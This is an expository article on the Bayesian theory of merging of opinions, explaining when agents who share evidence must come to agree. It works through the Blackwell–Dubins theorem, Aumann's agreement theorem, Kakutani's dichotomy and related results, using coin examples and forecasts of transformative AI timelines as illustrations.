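# Merging of opinions: when Bayesians who share evidence come to agree, and when they do not

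## What would it mean for two Bayesians to come to agree?

Merging of opinions is a topic in probability theory that philosophers and economists also study. The question is whether people must end up agreeing if they start with different probabilities for the same events, see the same evidence, and revise their probabilities correctly, which here means by Bayes' rule.

Two Bayesians who share a limited amount of evidence need not come to agree. Nielsen and Stewart show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that shared evidence can even push them further apart. The classic theorems assume that evidence keeps arriving forever. In the best known, from 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that the two will come to agree about future observations as long as neither rules out anything the other thinks possible. Agreement about the hidden facts behind the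 observations is harder to guarantee.

People disagree in this way about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did (forecasters' definitions vary). A person's timeline is their probability distribution over when it will arrive. Someone with a short timeline and someone with a long one can read the same test results and company accounts year after year. If a merging theorem applies to them and merging is reasonably quick, the dispute is temporary and more evidence should narrow it. If no theorem applies, both could keep updating correctly and still be far apart when governments and companies have to decide what to do. Nobody could then infer from the length of the dispute alone that one side was being unreasonable.

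### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

A person's prior is the set of probabilities they hold before taking some evidence into account. Their posterior is what Bayes' rule turns it into afterwards. The rule is easiest to use with odds, and Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gives it in a form that amounts to this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If the ratio is 1, the evidence favors neither hypothesis over the other.

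Suppose a coin lands heads either 80 per cent or 40 per cent of the time, and nobody knows which. That fact is the state, written θ, and each flip is a signal. A head is twice as probable in the first state as in the second, so it has a likelihood ratio of 2. Ana starts out 80 per cent sure of the first state, which is odds of 4 to 1. Ben gives it only 20 per cent, or 1 to 4. The coin then lands heads three times in a row. The flips are independent once the state is fixed, so the ratios multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Ana's odds rise to 32 to 1 (97 per cent) and Ben's to 2 to 1 (67 per cent). After three more heads, Ana's odds are 256 to 1 (99.6 per cent) and Ben's are 16 to 1 (94 per cent).

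Ana's odds were sixteen times Ben's at the start and still are at the end, because shared evidence multiplies both people's odds by the same number. The gap in their probabilities closes only because both sets of odds become so extreme that a factor of sixteen barely changes the probability. So their agreement depends on the evidence favouring one state more and more heavily as it accumulates.

It also depends on Ana and Ben using the same likelihood ratio, which people need not do. Nielsen and Stewart imagine two polling experts who learn which candidates have won the primaries of two parties. The first expert thinks one party has picked its weaker candidate, and lowers their probability that it will win the election from 5/12 to 1/3. The second thinks the same party has picked its stronger candidate, and raises their probability from 7/12 to 2/3. Neither expert has made a mistake, but the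 news has a likelihood ratio below 1 for the expert who was already less confident and above 1 for the other, which is exactly the condition under which evidence drives two people apart on a question.

### Measuring the distance between two people

Ana and Ben may differ on a great many events at once, so the theorems need a single number for how far apart they are. The usual choice is total variation distance. Go through every event, take the gap between the two people's probabilities for it, and keep the largest gap. In symbols, with P for one person's probabilities and Q for the other's,

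d(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

Here are two invented timelines with only three outcomes.

| Transformative AI arrives | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| before 2035 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| from 2035 to 2050 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| after 2050, or never | 0.2 | 0.6 |

When there are finitely many outcomes, the distance can be found by taking those to which Ana gives more probability than Ben does and subtracting his total from hers. These outcomes are the first two rows, where Ana has 0.8 and Ben 0.4, so the distance is 0.4. Their probabilities for any event made up of these three outcomes differ by at most that much. A distance of 0 would mean that they gave every event the same probability, and a distance of 1 that Ana was sure of something to which Ben gave no chance. The distance depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. If Ana and Ben gave a probability for each separate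 year, there would be more events to disagree about, and the distance could stay at 0.4 or rise but could not fall.

Nearly every theorem in the subject contains the phrase "almost surely", which means "with probability one". If someone flips a fair coin forever, it will almost surely land heads at some point. An endless run of tails is conceivable, but its probability is zero, because the chance of having seen only tails halves with each flip.

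Whether an event has probability one depends on whose probabilities are used. A person who is certain that a coin is fair holds that the share of heads will almost surely settle at exactly one half. A person who spreads their prior smoothly over every possible bias gives that outcome probability zero, as they do for any other exact share. So when a result says that two people will almost surely agree, we need to ask whose probabilities "almost surely" refers to.

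### Agreeing about what?

Ana and Ben might come to agree about the next observation, the whole future course of observations, or the state behind them. They can agree about one of these without agreeing about another, and a lot of confusion about the theorems comes from failing to distinguish them.

An example in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, separates the first two. A sceptic and an optimist watch the same coin, whose unknown bias could be anything. The sceptic's prior is equivalent to having already seen one head in nine flips, and the optimist's to having seen eight heads in nine. Before the first flip, the sceptic gives heads a probability of 1/9 and the optimist 8/9. After n flips with k heads, their probabilities for heads on the next flip are (1 + k)/(9 + n) and (8 + k)/(9 + n). The difference is 7/(9 + n), regardless of how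 many heads have come up.

In the lecture, they see 600 simulated flips of a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. By the end, their forecasts for the next flip differ by 7/609, or about 0.011, which most people would call agreement. But the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future is still 0.233, down from 0.99.

Both numbers are right. The second is larger because it also covers questions about the whole future that no single flip can settle, such as whether the share of heads over all the flips to come will end up below about 64 per cent. The sceptic gives that a probability of roughly 0.62 and the optimist roughly 0.38, so they disagree much more about this than about one flip.

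In the theorems, merging is the more demanding kind of agreement, because it requires the distance between two people's forecasts of the whole future to shrink to zero. Agreeing now about next year's test scores for AI systems isn't enough for merging, since the forecasters may still differ widely about the decade.

In the coin example, two people who agree about the whole future also agree about the hidden bias, because the long-run share of heads reveals it. This does not hold in general. Suppose the question is which of two mints made the coin, and both mints make identical coins. Ana is 90 per cent sure it was the first mint and Ben is 90 per cent sure it was the second. They can agree perfectly about every future flip, but each flip has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two mints, so no number of flips changes either person's opinion about which mint made the coin.

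The same can happen in disputes about AI. Two people might expect the same results over the next few years and still disagree about whether the methods behind those results can lead to transformative AI.

### Why subjective Bayesians wanted a theorem

On the subjective view, a probability is a person's degree of belief. The rules of probability require a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another and determine how to revise them, but leave the starting beliefs, called priors, largely free. Two scientists with different priors can therefore draw different conclusions from the same experiment. Critics took this to mean that Bayesian science had no claim to objectivity.

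Suppes (1966), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Paradoxes of Confirmation*, describes the dispute at the time between Bayesians and the inductive logicians, followers of Rudolf Carnap who hoped to build probabilities up from the elementary statements of a formal language. The logicians were "scandalized" that Bayesian priors were so vague and personal. Suppes thought this was unavoidable. Someone who follows politics will judge a party's chances at the next election from many facts, drawn from sources of very uneven reliability. Nobody could set all of that out as a list of elementary propositions, but a prior can sum it up.

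Suppes thinks experiments solve this problem. A well-designed one will "swamp divergent prior distributions", so that it hardly matters which of them a person began with. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage had made the same case in 1963. In a passage that Nielsen and Stewart quote, they wrote that the way evidence draws together opinions that start far apart is "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'". On this account, a community of inquirers reaches objectivity by the end of its inquiry. Charles Peirce had said much earlier that a sound method must bring everyone to the same final conclusion, and the theorems seemed to show that Bayes' rule was such a method.

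The argument is still used. In *Deceptive Credences* (2020), Gong, Kadane and colleagues call a closely related argument a "familiar defense" of subjective Bayesianism. In their version, a Bayesian with enough evidence almost surely becomes certain of whichever hypothesis is true, a result that Savage had proved for a simple case. Two people who both become certain of the truth also agree with each other. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2022) makes consensus itself the standard, on the ground that rival scientific opinions ought to respond to new facts in a way that can resolve the dispute.

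How reassuring this is depends on the conditions. Suppes mentions a "very general theorem" without stating it, and claims only that two priors from a large class will come as close together as anyone likes, given a broad class of experiments and enough observations. A laboratory scientist can often meet those conditions by designing the right experiment and repeating it, while someone forecasting transformative AI mostly has to take the evidence that turns up.

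### Aumann's theorem is about something else

Another famous result about Bayesian agreement is easy to mistake for a merging theorem. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their probabilities, and trust each other, have this common knowledge.

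Aumann uses a coin to illustrate how two Bayesians can come to agree. The coin's bias could be anything, with every value equally likely, and each person tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each has made several tosses and neither knows how many the other made, one exchange may not be enough, because 2/3 could come from one toss or from many. They then keep announcing and revising their probabilities until the numbers match.

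The proof starts with an event A and the smallest event C that is common knowledge between the two people. C divides into cases according to what the first person might have learned. That person's posterior for A must be the same number, q₁, in every case, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The prior probability of A given C is a weighted average of the posteriors in these cases, so it is also q₁. By the same reasoning, it equals the second person's posterior, q₂. Since the two people share a prior, q₁ = q₂.

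Agreement of this sort can leave a good deal of information unused. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives an example with four equally likely states, 1 to 4. One person learns that the state is 1 or 2, the other learns that it is 1 or 3, and each is asked for the probability that it is 1 or 4. Both say 1/2, so they agree at once and have nothing further to tell each other. If they had pooled what they knew, they would have learned that the state was 1 and that the probability was therefore 1.

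The theorem also requires more than a shared prior. According to *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015), Aumann's proof implicitly assumes, among other things, that the two people commonly know which prior they share and that both update on it by Bayes' rule.

In merging, unlike in Aumann's set-up, the priors differ and the evidence is shared. Ana and Ben watch the same coin, so they have no private observations to trade. However often Ben announces his posterior, Ana can learn at most what his prior was. Aumann's proof fails for them at its last step, because the averaging gives Ana's prior probability of A given C for her and Ben's for him, and the two need not be equal.

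The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann built on that assumption, though he was not sure of it. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily" about probabilities, which might be evidence against Harsanyi's view, or might only mean that each suspects the other of some systematic bias in reasoning.

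If two forecasters disagree about timelines because one works at an AI company and has seen results that the other has not, conversation ought to resolve much of the disagreement. If they disagree because their priors differ, Aumann himself says there is no sense in trying to reconcile them by exchanging opinions. Only evidence they have yet to see could then bring them together.

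## What did Blackwell and Dubins prove, and why is it true?

Blackwell and Dubins found a condition under which two people who share evidence must come to agree. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, a talk at a memorial conference, summarized their theorem as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". Their theorem replaces "not too opinionated" with an exact condition.

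### The statement

Let P be Ana's probabilities and Q be Ben's. Both see the same infinite sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … of observations, and each updates on the first n. Let dₙ be the total variation distance between their updated forecasts of all later observations, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same future event.

Blackwell and Dubins proved that if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then with probability 1 under Q, dₙ goes to 0 as n grows.

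Absolute continuity here means that if Ana gives an event probability zero, so does Ben. In other words, Ana allows for everything that Ben thinks possible. Their probabilities can otherwise differ by any amount, so Ben may give 0.99 to an event to which Ana gives one in a billion.

The events include facts about the whole infinite sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the theorem to the hypothesis that all ravens are black. No finite number of ravens could prove it, yet two people who meet the condition will end up with nearly the same probability for it. The condition must also hold for these events, which makes it harder to meet than it looks. Two people can agree about which finite runs of coin flips are possible and still disagree about whether the share of heads could settle at exactly one half.

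The other conditions are mild. Both people's probabilities must be countably additive, which means that for any endless list of events of which at most one can happen, the probability that one of them happens equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Each person's updated probabilities must also form a proper distribution over the future, whatever the data. This second condition always holds when each observation can take only finitely many values, and *Essays on Learning and Induction* proves a version of the theorem that doesn't require it.

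The theorem holds even if the observations depend on one another or the process producing them changes over time. Ana and Ben could be watching coin tosses or the news, where each report depends on earlier ones.

### Who is certain that they will merge?

"Almost surely according to Q" means that Ben is certain their opinions will merge, though Ana may not be. Suppose Ben is sure that a coin favours tails, and his prior is uniform over probabilities of heads from 0 to ½. Ana's is uniform from 0 to 1. No event is more than twice as probable for Ben as for Ana, so Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P and the theorem applies.

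QuantEcon works out that the distance between their forecasts always equals Ana's current probability that the coin favours heads. Ben is certain that the coin doesn't, so he is certain that Ana will find this out and come to agree with him. Ana thinks there is an even chance that it does, in which case the distance will rise to 1, because no run of heads can persuade Ben of something he has ruled out. QuantEcon drew 40 coins from Ana's prior and simulated 3,000 flips of each. Every time, the distance ended within 0.004 of either 0 or 1.

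For Ana to be certain of merging, P must also be absolutely continuous with respect to Q, meaning that Ben gives positive probability to every event that Ana does. The theorem then applies with their roles exchanged, and the distance between their opinions is the same in either order.

Liang states the theorem in this two-way form for people who agree about the signal distributions and differ only in their priors for the state. The theorem then applies if the two priors give probability zero to the same sets of states, which is much easier to check than a condition on infinite sequences.

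The condition is also necessary, a result that *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* credits to the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. The result assumes that Ana gives positive probability to every finite record that Ben thinks possible, since otherwise she might have no way to update. *Essays on Learning and Induction* gives a short proof. Suppose Ana gives some event probability zero and Ben gives it 0.1. Ana's probability stays at zero whatever she sees. Ben's may change, but his expectation of it stays at 0.1, because a Bayesian's expected posterior always equals the prior. Ben therefore expects the distance to be at least 0.1 at every future date, so he cannot be certain that it will vanish.

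Q can also be the probabilities that actually govern the data, rather than somebody's opinion. A forecaster who meets the condition will then almost surely come to forecast as well as someone who knew those probabilities. Kalai and Lehrer used this idea to show that players who meet the condition, and who learn about one another over many rounds of a game, come to play roughly as in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy.

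### A ratio that settles down

The proof rests on one number, which is the probability that Ben gave to the data so far divided by the probability that Ana gave to it:

Zₙ = Q(x₁, …, xₙ) / P(x₁, …, xₙ).

This is a likelihood ratio that compares Ben's whole set of expectations with Ana's. It starts at 1, and each new observation multiplies it by Ben's forecast probability for that observation divided by Ana's.

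The ratio is a martingale under P, which means that Ana's expectation of its next value, given the data so far, always equals its present value. A gambler's wealth in a fair game behaves in the same way. To check this, suppose that Ana gives probability p(x) to the next observation being x, and Ben gives it q(x). Ana's expectation of the multiplier is

Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1,

because Ben's probabilities add up to 1. If Ben gave some probability to an observation that Ana had ruled out, the sum would miss it and come to less than 1, so the argument already needs absolute continuity.

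Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that never goes below zero almost surely converges to a finite limit. Roughly, it cannot swing up and down forever. If it kept dropping below 1 and climbing back above 2, a gambler could buy at each low, sell at each high, and expect to make unlimited money from a fair game. So Ana is certain that Zₙ converges to a finite number, Z∞. Ben is certain of it too, because he gives probability zero to every event to which Ana gives probability zero.

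Ben is also certain that the limit is not zero. Under absolute continuity, we can get his probability for any event A by weighting Ana's probabilities with Z∞:

Q(A) = E[Z∞ × 1_A].

Here E is Ana's expectation, and 1_A equals 1 if A happens and 0 if it does not. The formula follows from the Radon–Nikodym theorem. It requires absolute continuity, because no weight could give a positive probability to an event to which Ana gives probability zero. Now let A be the event that Z∞ is zero. The expression in brackets is then zero whatever happens, so Ben's probability for A is zero.

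### From the ratio to the distance

After n observations, the same method turns Ana's forecasts into Ben's, with weights of Z∞/Zₙ. If "| n" means "given the first n observations", the gap between their probabilities for an event A is

Q(A | n) − P(A | n) = E[(Z∞/Zₙ − 1) × 1_A | n].

The gap is largest when A consists of exactly those sequences on which the ratio ends up above its present value. Ana expects rises and falls in the ratio to balance, because it is a martingale, so the rises make up half of the total movement she expects. This gives an exact formula for the distance:

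dₙ = E[|Z∞ − Zₙ| | n] / (2Zₙ).

In words, take the amount by which Ana expects the ratio still to move, as a fraction of its present value, and halve it.

The denominator approaches 2Z∞, which Ben is certain is positive. We still need to show that the numerator goes to zero. This does not follow immediately from the convergence of Zₙ, because a tiny chance of an enormous later rise could keep the expected movement large. QuantEcon therefore caps the ratio at a large number and handles the excess separately.

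*Essays on Learning and Induction* has a shorter argument. Expected rises equal expected falls, so it is enough to put a limit on the falls, and a positive number cannot fall to zero or above by more than its own size. Pick any small number ε. Falls of up to ε/2 add at most ε/2 to the expected fall. Bigger falls add at most Zₙ times Ana's probability that one will happen. Doubling the total to include the rises gives

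E[|Z∞ − Zₙ| | n] ≤ ε + 2Zₙ × P(Zₙ − Z∞ > ε/2 | n).

The probability on the right goes to zero. Since the ratio converges, there is almost surely some time m after which it is never more than ε/2 above its limit. Whether the ratio is ever that high after m is a fact about the whole sequence, and a theorem of Paul Lévy implies that Ana's probability for any such fact almost surely goes to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. So her probability that the ratio is ever that high after m goes to zero. After m, her probability of a fall bigger than ε/2 can be no larger than this, so it also goes to zero. Since ε can be as small as we like, the numerator goes to zero, and so does the distance.

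If Ana and Ben disagreed substantially about some future event, then learning whether it happened would be evidence for one set of expectations over the other, and the ratio would move. Once the ratio has settled, it will not move substantially again, so Ana and Ben can no longer disagree substantially about the future.

### A sceptic and an optimist watch a coin

QuantEcon's coin example illustrates this numerically with a sceptic, here called Ben, and an optimist, here called Ana. Ben's prior over the coin's probability of heads, p, is Beta(1,8), where the parameters act as counts of one head and eight tails. Ana's is Beta(8,1). Ben's prior density is 8(1 − p)⁷, which is highest near 0, and Ana's is 8p⁷, which is highest near 1. Both densities are positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so each prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

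After 100 flips with 65 heads, Ben's forecast of heads is 66/109, or 0.61, and Ana's is 73/109, or 0.67.

The ratio has a simple form in this example. After h heads and t tails,

Zₙ = [(t + 1)(t + 2) … (t + 7)] / [(h + 1)(h + 2) … (h + 7)].

After 65 heads and 35 tails, the ratio is about 0.018, so Ben gave this record about 1/55 of the probability that Ana gave it. Another head would multiply the ratio by 66/73, and a tail would multiply it by 43/36. Ana's expected multiplier is therefore 73/109 × 66/73 + 36/109 × 43/36 = 1, as the martingale property requires.

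The table follows a coin that comes up heads exactly 65 per cent of the time.

| Flips | Heads | Ben's forecast of heads | Ana's forecast of heads | Ratio Zₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.889 | 1 |
| 20 | 13 | 0.483 | 0.724 | 0.0443 |
| 100 | 65 | 0.606 | 0.670 | 0.0183 |
| 1,000 | 650 | 0.645 | 0.652 | 0.0136 |
| 10,000 | 6,500 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.0132 |

The forecasts come together, but the ratio does not return to 1 unless the coin is fair. If the share of heads settles at p, each of the seven factors (t + 1)/(h + 1), (t + 2)/(h + 2) and so on approaches (1 − p)/p, so the ratio approaches ((1 − p)/p)⁷. For p = 0.65 that limit is about 0.0131, or 1/76, which equals Ben's prior density at 0.65 divided by Ana's.

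The ratio is still 1 to 76 although the two people now agree, because it covers the whole record, including the early flips, which Ben predicted badly. If the first flip is a head, that alone cuts the ratio to 1/8. Ben never makes up for those early predictions, but merging requires only that the ratio settle. After 10,000 flips, another head multiplies it by 0.999 and a tail by 1.002, so one more flip hardly changes it. Agreement about the whole future takes longer than agreement about the next flip, because many small changes to the ratio can combine into a large one.

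*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) proves that, even when absolute continuity fails, two people's forecasts merge on almost every sequence (under P) on which the ratio settles at a positive number. When Ben was sure that the coin favoured tails and Ana was not, the ratio would settle at 2 if he was right, and their forecasts would merge. If he was wrong, the ratio would settle at 0 and their forecasts would not merge.

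### Betting against people who disagree

Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, reaches a related conclusion without assuming absolute continuity. At every step, two forecasters announce probabilities for the whole future, which they need not derive by Bayes' rule. A player called Sceptic starts with a separate unit of play money for betting against each forecaster, at prices equal to that forecaster's own probabilities, and may never go into debt. A forecaster fails if the money Sceptic has from betting against them grows without limit. Vovk proves that Sceptic has a strategy guaranteeing that either the forecasts converge in total variation or at least one forecaster fails.

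A single round of betting shows how the strategy works. Suppose Ana gives some event a probability of 0.2 and Ben gives it 0.8. Sceptic can place bets that multiply the money set aside for betting against Ana by 2.5 if the event happens and by 0.625 if it does not. Ana has to regard this as fair, since 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1. The bets against Ben have the opposite payoffs. Whatever happens, one sum is multiplied by 2.5 and the other by 0.625, so their product grows by a factor of about 1.56.

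In general, suppose the forecasters give probabilities p(x) and q(x) to each possible outcome x of the next few observations. Let H be the sum of √(p(x)q(x)) over the outcomes. H is 1 if their forecasts are identical and smaller if they differ. Sceptic can bet so that the money held against one forecaster, multiplied by the money held against the other, grows by a factor of 1/H² whatever happens. Whenever the forecasts for the whole future are clearly apart, H is clearly below 1 over some long enough finite stretch of it. So if such disagreement kept recurring forever, the product would grow without limit, and so would Sceptic's money against at least one forecaster.

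Two forecasters therefore cannot both keep passing the test while disagreeing forever about the observable future. This holds even for the stubborn Ben who has ruled out a coin that favours heads. If the coin does favour heads, the disagreement lasts, but Ben's forecasts fail the test.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem puts no limit on how long merging takes. Suppose Ana and Ben agree about everything except whether transformative AI will arrive in 2040, to which Ana gives 0.9 and Ben gives 0.1, and suppose that nothing they see beforehand bears on it. They meet the theorem's condition in both directions, but the distance between their forecasts stays at 0.8 until 2040, when it drops to zero. Vovk's version has the same limitation, and Vovk knows of no result about forecasts of the infinite future that applies after a finite number of observations.

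The distance also doesn't have to shrink steadily. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that an experiment has an even chance of going ahead. If it does, Ana gives it a 0.9 probability of success and Ben gives it 0.1. If it doesn't, they agree about everything. The distance between them is 0.4 now, but it will double to 0.8 if they learn that the experiment is going ahead, even though neither has made a mistake.

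The theorem covers only events in the sequence of observations, so it cannot settle a disagreement like the one about the two identical mints.

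## How much must they agree on before the evidence arrives?

Suppose Ana is certain that a coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time, and Ben is certain that the figure is 30 per cent. QuantEcon uses two such people to show what can happen when absolute continuity fails. Bayes' rule can't change a probability of one, so neither of them learns anything about the bias from the flips. After a thousand heads in a row, Ben would still put the chance of heads on the next flip at 30 per cent.

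Ana and Ben differ by 0.45 about the next flip, but the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is 1 and stays at 1. Ana is certain that the share of heads will settle at 0.75, and Ben gives that no chance. Two priors are mutually singular when, as here, some event has probability one under one and zero under the other. The distance grows quickly with the number of flips forecast. For the next ten flips together it is already 0.87, because Ana gives a probability of 0.92 to six or more heads and Ben gives it only 0.05.

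Ana and Ben both give a positive probability to every finite run of heads and tails. They fail the condition only on events that concern the whole infinite sequence, so asking them which results they thought possible would not reveal the failure.

### How quickly a difference has to fade

Ana and Ben are dogmatic, but milder differences might disappear as evidence arrives. In 1948 the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani worked out how mild the differences must be when both people regard the observations as independent. His result allows the distribution to change from one observation to the next, and the two people to disagree about it, as long as they agree on which values each observation can take.

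For the mth observation, let Hₘ be the measure of overlap from Vovk's betting strategy, the sum of √(p(x)q(x)) over the possible values x, where p(x) is Ana's probability and q(x) is Ben's. Kakutani proved that the priors are either absolutely continuous with respect to each other, if the infinite product H₁H₂H₃⋯ is positive, or mutually singular, if it is zero.

The reason lies in the likelihood ratio Zₙ, Ben's probability for the data so far divided by Ana's. Each observation multiplies √Zₙ by √(q(x)/p(x)), and Ana's expectation of that multiplier is

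Σ p(x) × √(q(x)/p(x)) = Σ √(p(x)q(x)) = Hₘ.

So Ana's expectation of √Zₙ is H₁ × H₂ × … × Hₙ. If this product shrinks to zero, she is certain that the ratio Zₙ goes to zero. By the same argument with the roles swapped, Ben is certain that Zₙ grows without limit. Because they are certain of incompatible outcomes, their priors are mutually singular. If the product instead converges to a positive number, the ratio converges as the merging theorem requires. For the two dogmatists, H is 0.893 at every flip, so the product is about 0.003 after 50 flips.

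QuantEcon applies this to normally distributed measurements with standard deviation 1. Ana expects every measurement to have mean zero, while Ben expects the mth to have mean μₘ. Since the measurements are continuous, an integral replaces the sum, and Hₘ is exp(−μₘ²/8). The product is therefore positive exactly when the squared gaps μₘ² have a finite sum.

If Ben's means shrink like c/m, the squares add up to c² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is finite, so the two people's opinions merge. They never merge if the means shrink like c/√m, because the squares then add up to c² × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. The table gives the distances for c = 2, calculated with QuantEcon's formula 2Φ(σ/2) − 1, where σ² is the sum of the squared gaps over the relevant observations and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

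| Measurements so far | Means c/m: next measurement | Means c/m: whole future | Means c/√m: next measurement | Means c/√m: whole future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.683 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 1 |

In both cases the two people come to agree about the next measurement. You can't tell from any finite set of their forecasts whether their opinions will merge, because that depends on how fast their remaining differences shrink over infinitely many future measurements.

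Ana and Ben also learn nothing from the evidence in this example. They treat the measurements as independent and have fixed all their forecasts in advance, so they can merge only if their priors already agreed about the distant future.

### Why a mild-looking condition is strong

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, suggest that the condition became popular because people carry over intuitions from finite cases. With finitely many outcomes, Ana and Ben can meet it by giving every outcome a positive probability, however small, which only a dogmatist would refuse to do.

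Over infinite sequences, nobody can give every possibility a positive probability. The share of heads, for example, might settle at any value between 0 and 1. At most ten of these values can have a probability of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on, so all the values with positive probability would fit on one numbered list. No such list can hold every number between 0 and 1, so everyone must give probability zero to nearly all of the possible values, however open-minded they are. Whether two people's opinions merge therefore depends on whether they give probability zero to the same events.

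With finitely many outcomes, the uniform prior is the usual model of an open mind, and every other prior is absolutely continuous with respect to it. But over infinite sequences of heads and tails, the uniform prior gives every initial sequence of a given length the same probability, so anyone who holds it is certain that the coin is fair. Miller and Sanchirico call this prior highly "opinionated".

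They can also bet on their lasting disagreement. Suppose Ben pays Ana $2.11 for every head, and Ana pays Ben $2.33 for every tail. Ana expects to gain about a dollar a flip because her probability for heads is 0.75, and Ben expects to gain the same because his is 0.30. By the law of large numbers, each is then certain of winning about a dollar a flip on average in the long run, which cannot happen to both.

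The same construction works for any recurring disagreement. Suppose the two people's probabilities repeatedly differ by more than some fixed ε on events that a finite number of observations will settle. They bet on one such event, wait for the result, and then bet on the next disagreement. No stake needs to exceed 2/ε, and the results of the bets are uncorrelated, so the law of large numbers applies again. If the disagreements never stop, each person is certain of winning on average, so they disagree about what is possible.

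This amounts to another proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, but Miller and Sanchirico think it makes the theorem less impressive. Absolute continuity rules out an endless series of bets that both sides expect to win. Assuming absolute continuity is therefore close to assuming that the disagreement will end, unless someone can say independently what the condition would look like in a person's behaviour.

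Ana and Ben could guarantee the condition by drawing up a common list of hypotheses and each giving every hypothesis on it some probability. Kalai and Lehrer's related assumption for games, the "grain of truth", is that a player's prior gives positive weight to the probabilities that actually govern play. Miller and Sanchirico object that there are far more hypotheses than any list can hold. Two people who have settled on the same list, or one person whose list happens to include the truth, has done most of the learning before the first observation.

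They allow one important exception, which Blackwell and Dubins had already pointed out. If two people are both sure that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and only a few numbers in it are unknown, then absolute continuity is reasonable to expect. The sceptic and the optimist who watched a coin were in this position. They disagreed strongly about the coin's bias, but both assumed that it had a single constant bias.

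### Picking two priors at random

If absolute continuity is demanding, how often should we expect it to hold? Miller and Sanchirico (1997), in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, asked what would happen if two people received their priors at random. A prior over infinite sequences is equivalent to a list of probabilities for the next observation, one list entry for every possible finite record. Any such list is consistent with Bayes' rule, which doesn't require Ana's forecast after 600 flips to resemble her forecast after 599, or to resemble Ben's.

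Picking a prior at random then means filling in this list at random. No single way of doing so is correct, so the theorem covers a wide range. It requires that, along each infinite sequence of observations, either the randomly chosen forecasts do not concentrate on any particular value in the long run, or they keep varying and those far apart in the sequence are nearly independent. If two people draw their priors separately in such a way, then with probability one the priors are mutually singular, and failure to merge is in this sense generic. Each person is also certain that the two people's forecasts will fail to converge with each other, even for just the next observation.

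In one example, everyone in a population is certain of some bias for a coin, and the biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two people picked at random have zero chance of being certain of the same bias, and people certain of different biases will disagree forever. In another example, each of a person's forecasts is either 1/3 or 2/3, chosen by a separate fair coin flip. Two such people will disagree about half of the time, however long they watch.

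The result depends heavily on its conditions, though. Suppose everyone in the population has a smooth prior over the bias of a coin. After a long record, all their forecasts lie close to the share of heads so far, so the forecasts concentrate on one value and stop varying. Neither condition holds, and the theorem doesn't apply. The result therefore leaves out groups of people who learn in similar ways, who are the people one would expect to merge. It better supports the narrower claim that Bayes' rule by itself does nothing to make people learn in similar ways. Miller and Sanchirico conclude that theories of learning need real restrictions on what people believe, preferably drawn from experiments on how they behave.

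### Consensus or polarization

Kakutani's dichotomy covers people who treat the observations as independent. People who learn can fall between his two cases, because part of what Ana believes may be compatible with Ben's prior while the rest is not. Nielsen and Stewart worked out what she should then expect. They begin with a standard result in measure theory, the Lebesgue decomposition, which splits Ana's prior P into two parts:

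P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ.

Here Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's prior Q, while Pˢ and Q are mutually singular. The weight δ measures how nearly Ana meets the condition, from 0, where her prior and Ben's are mutually singular, to 1, where she meets it in full.

Nielsen and Stewart assume that Ben gives positive probability to every finite record that Ana thinks possible, and that the evidence eventually settles every event Ana and Ben consider. They prove that Ana's probability that the distance between her opinions and Ben's will go to 0 is δ, and her probability that it will go to 1 is 1 − δ. They call this result the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law.

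Suppose Ben is still certain that the bias is 0.30, but Ana now gives that value a probability of 0.2 and her own value, 0.75, a probability of 0.8. Here δ is 0.2. The distance between them always equals her current probability for 0.75, so it starts at 0.8. Ana is certain that she will eventually learn from the flips which value is right. The distance will fall to 0 if the bias is 0.30 and rise to 1 if it is 0.75, because she will then be sure of a value that Ben has ruled out. It may pass through 0.6 on the way, but Ana gives zero probability to it settling there or swinging back and forth forever.

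Ben, meanwhile, is certain that they will merge, since Ana now allows for the only bias he believes in.

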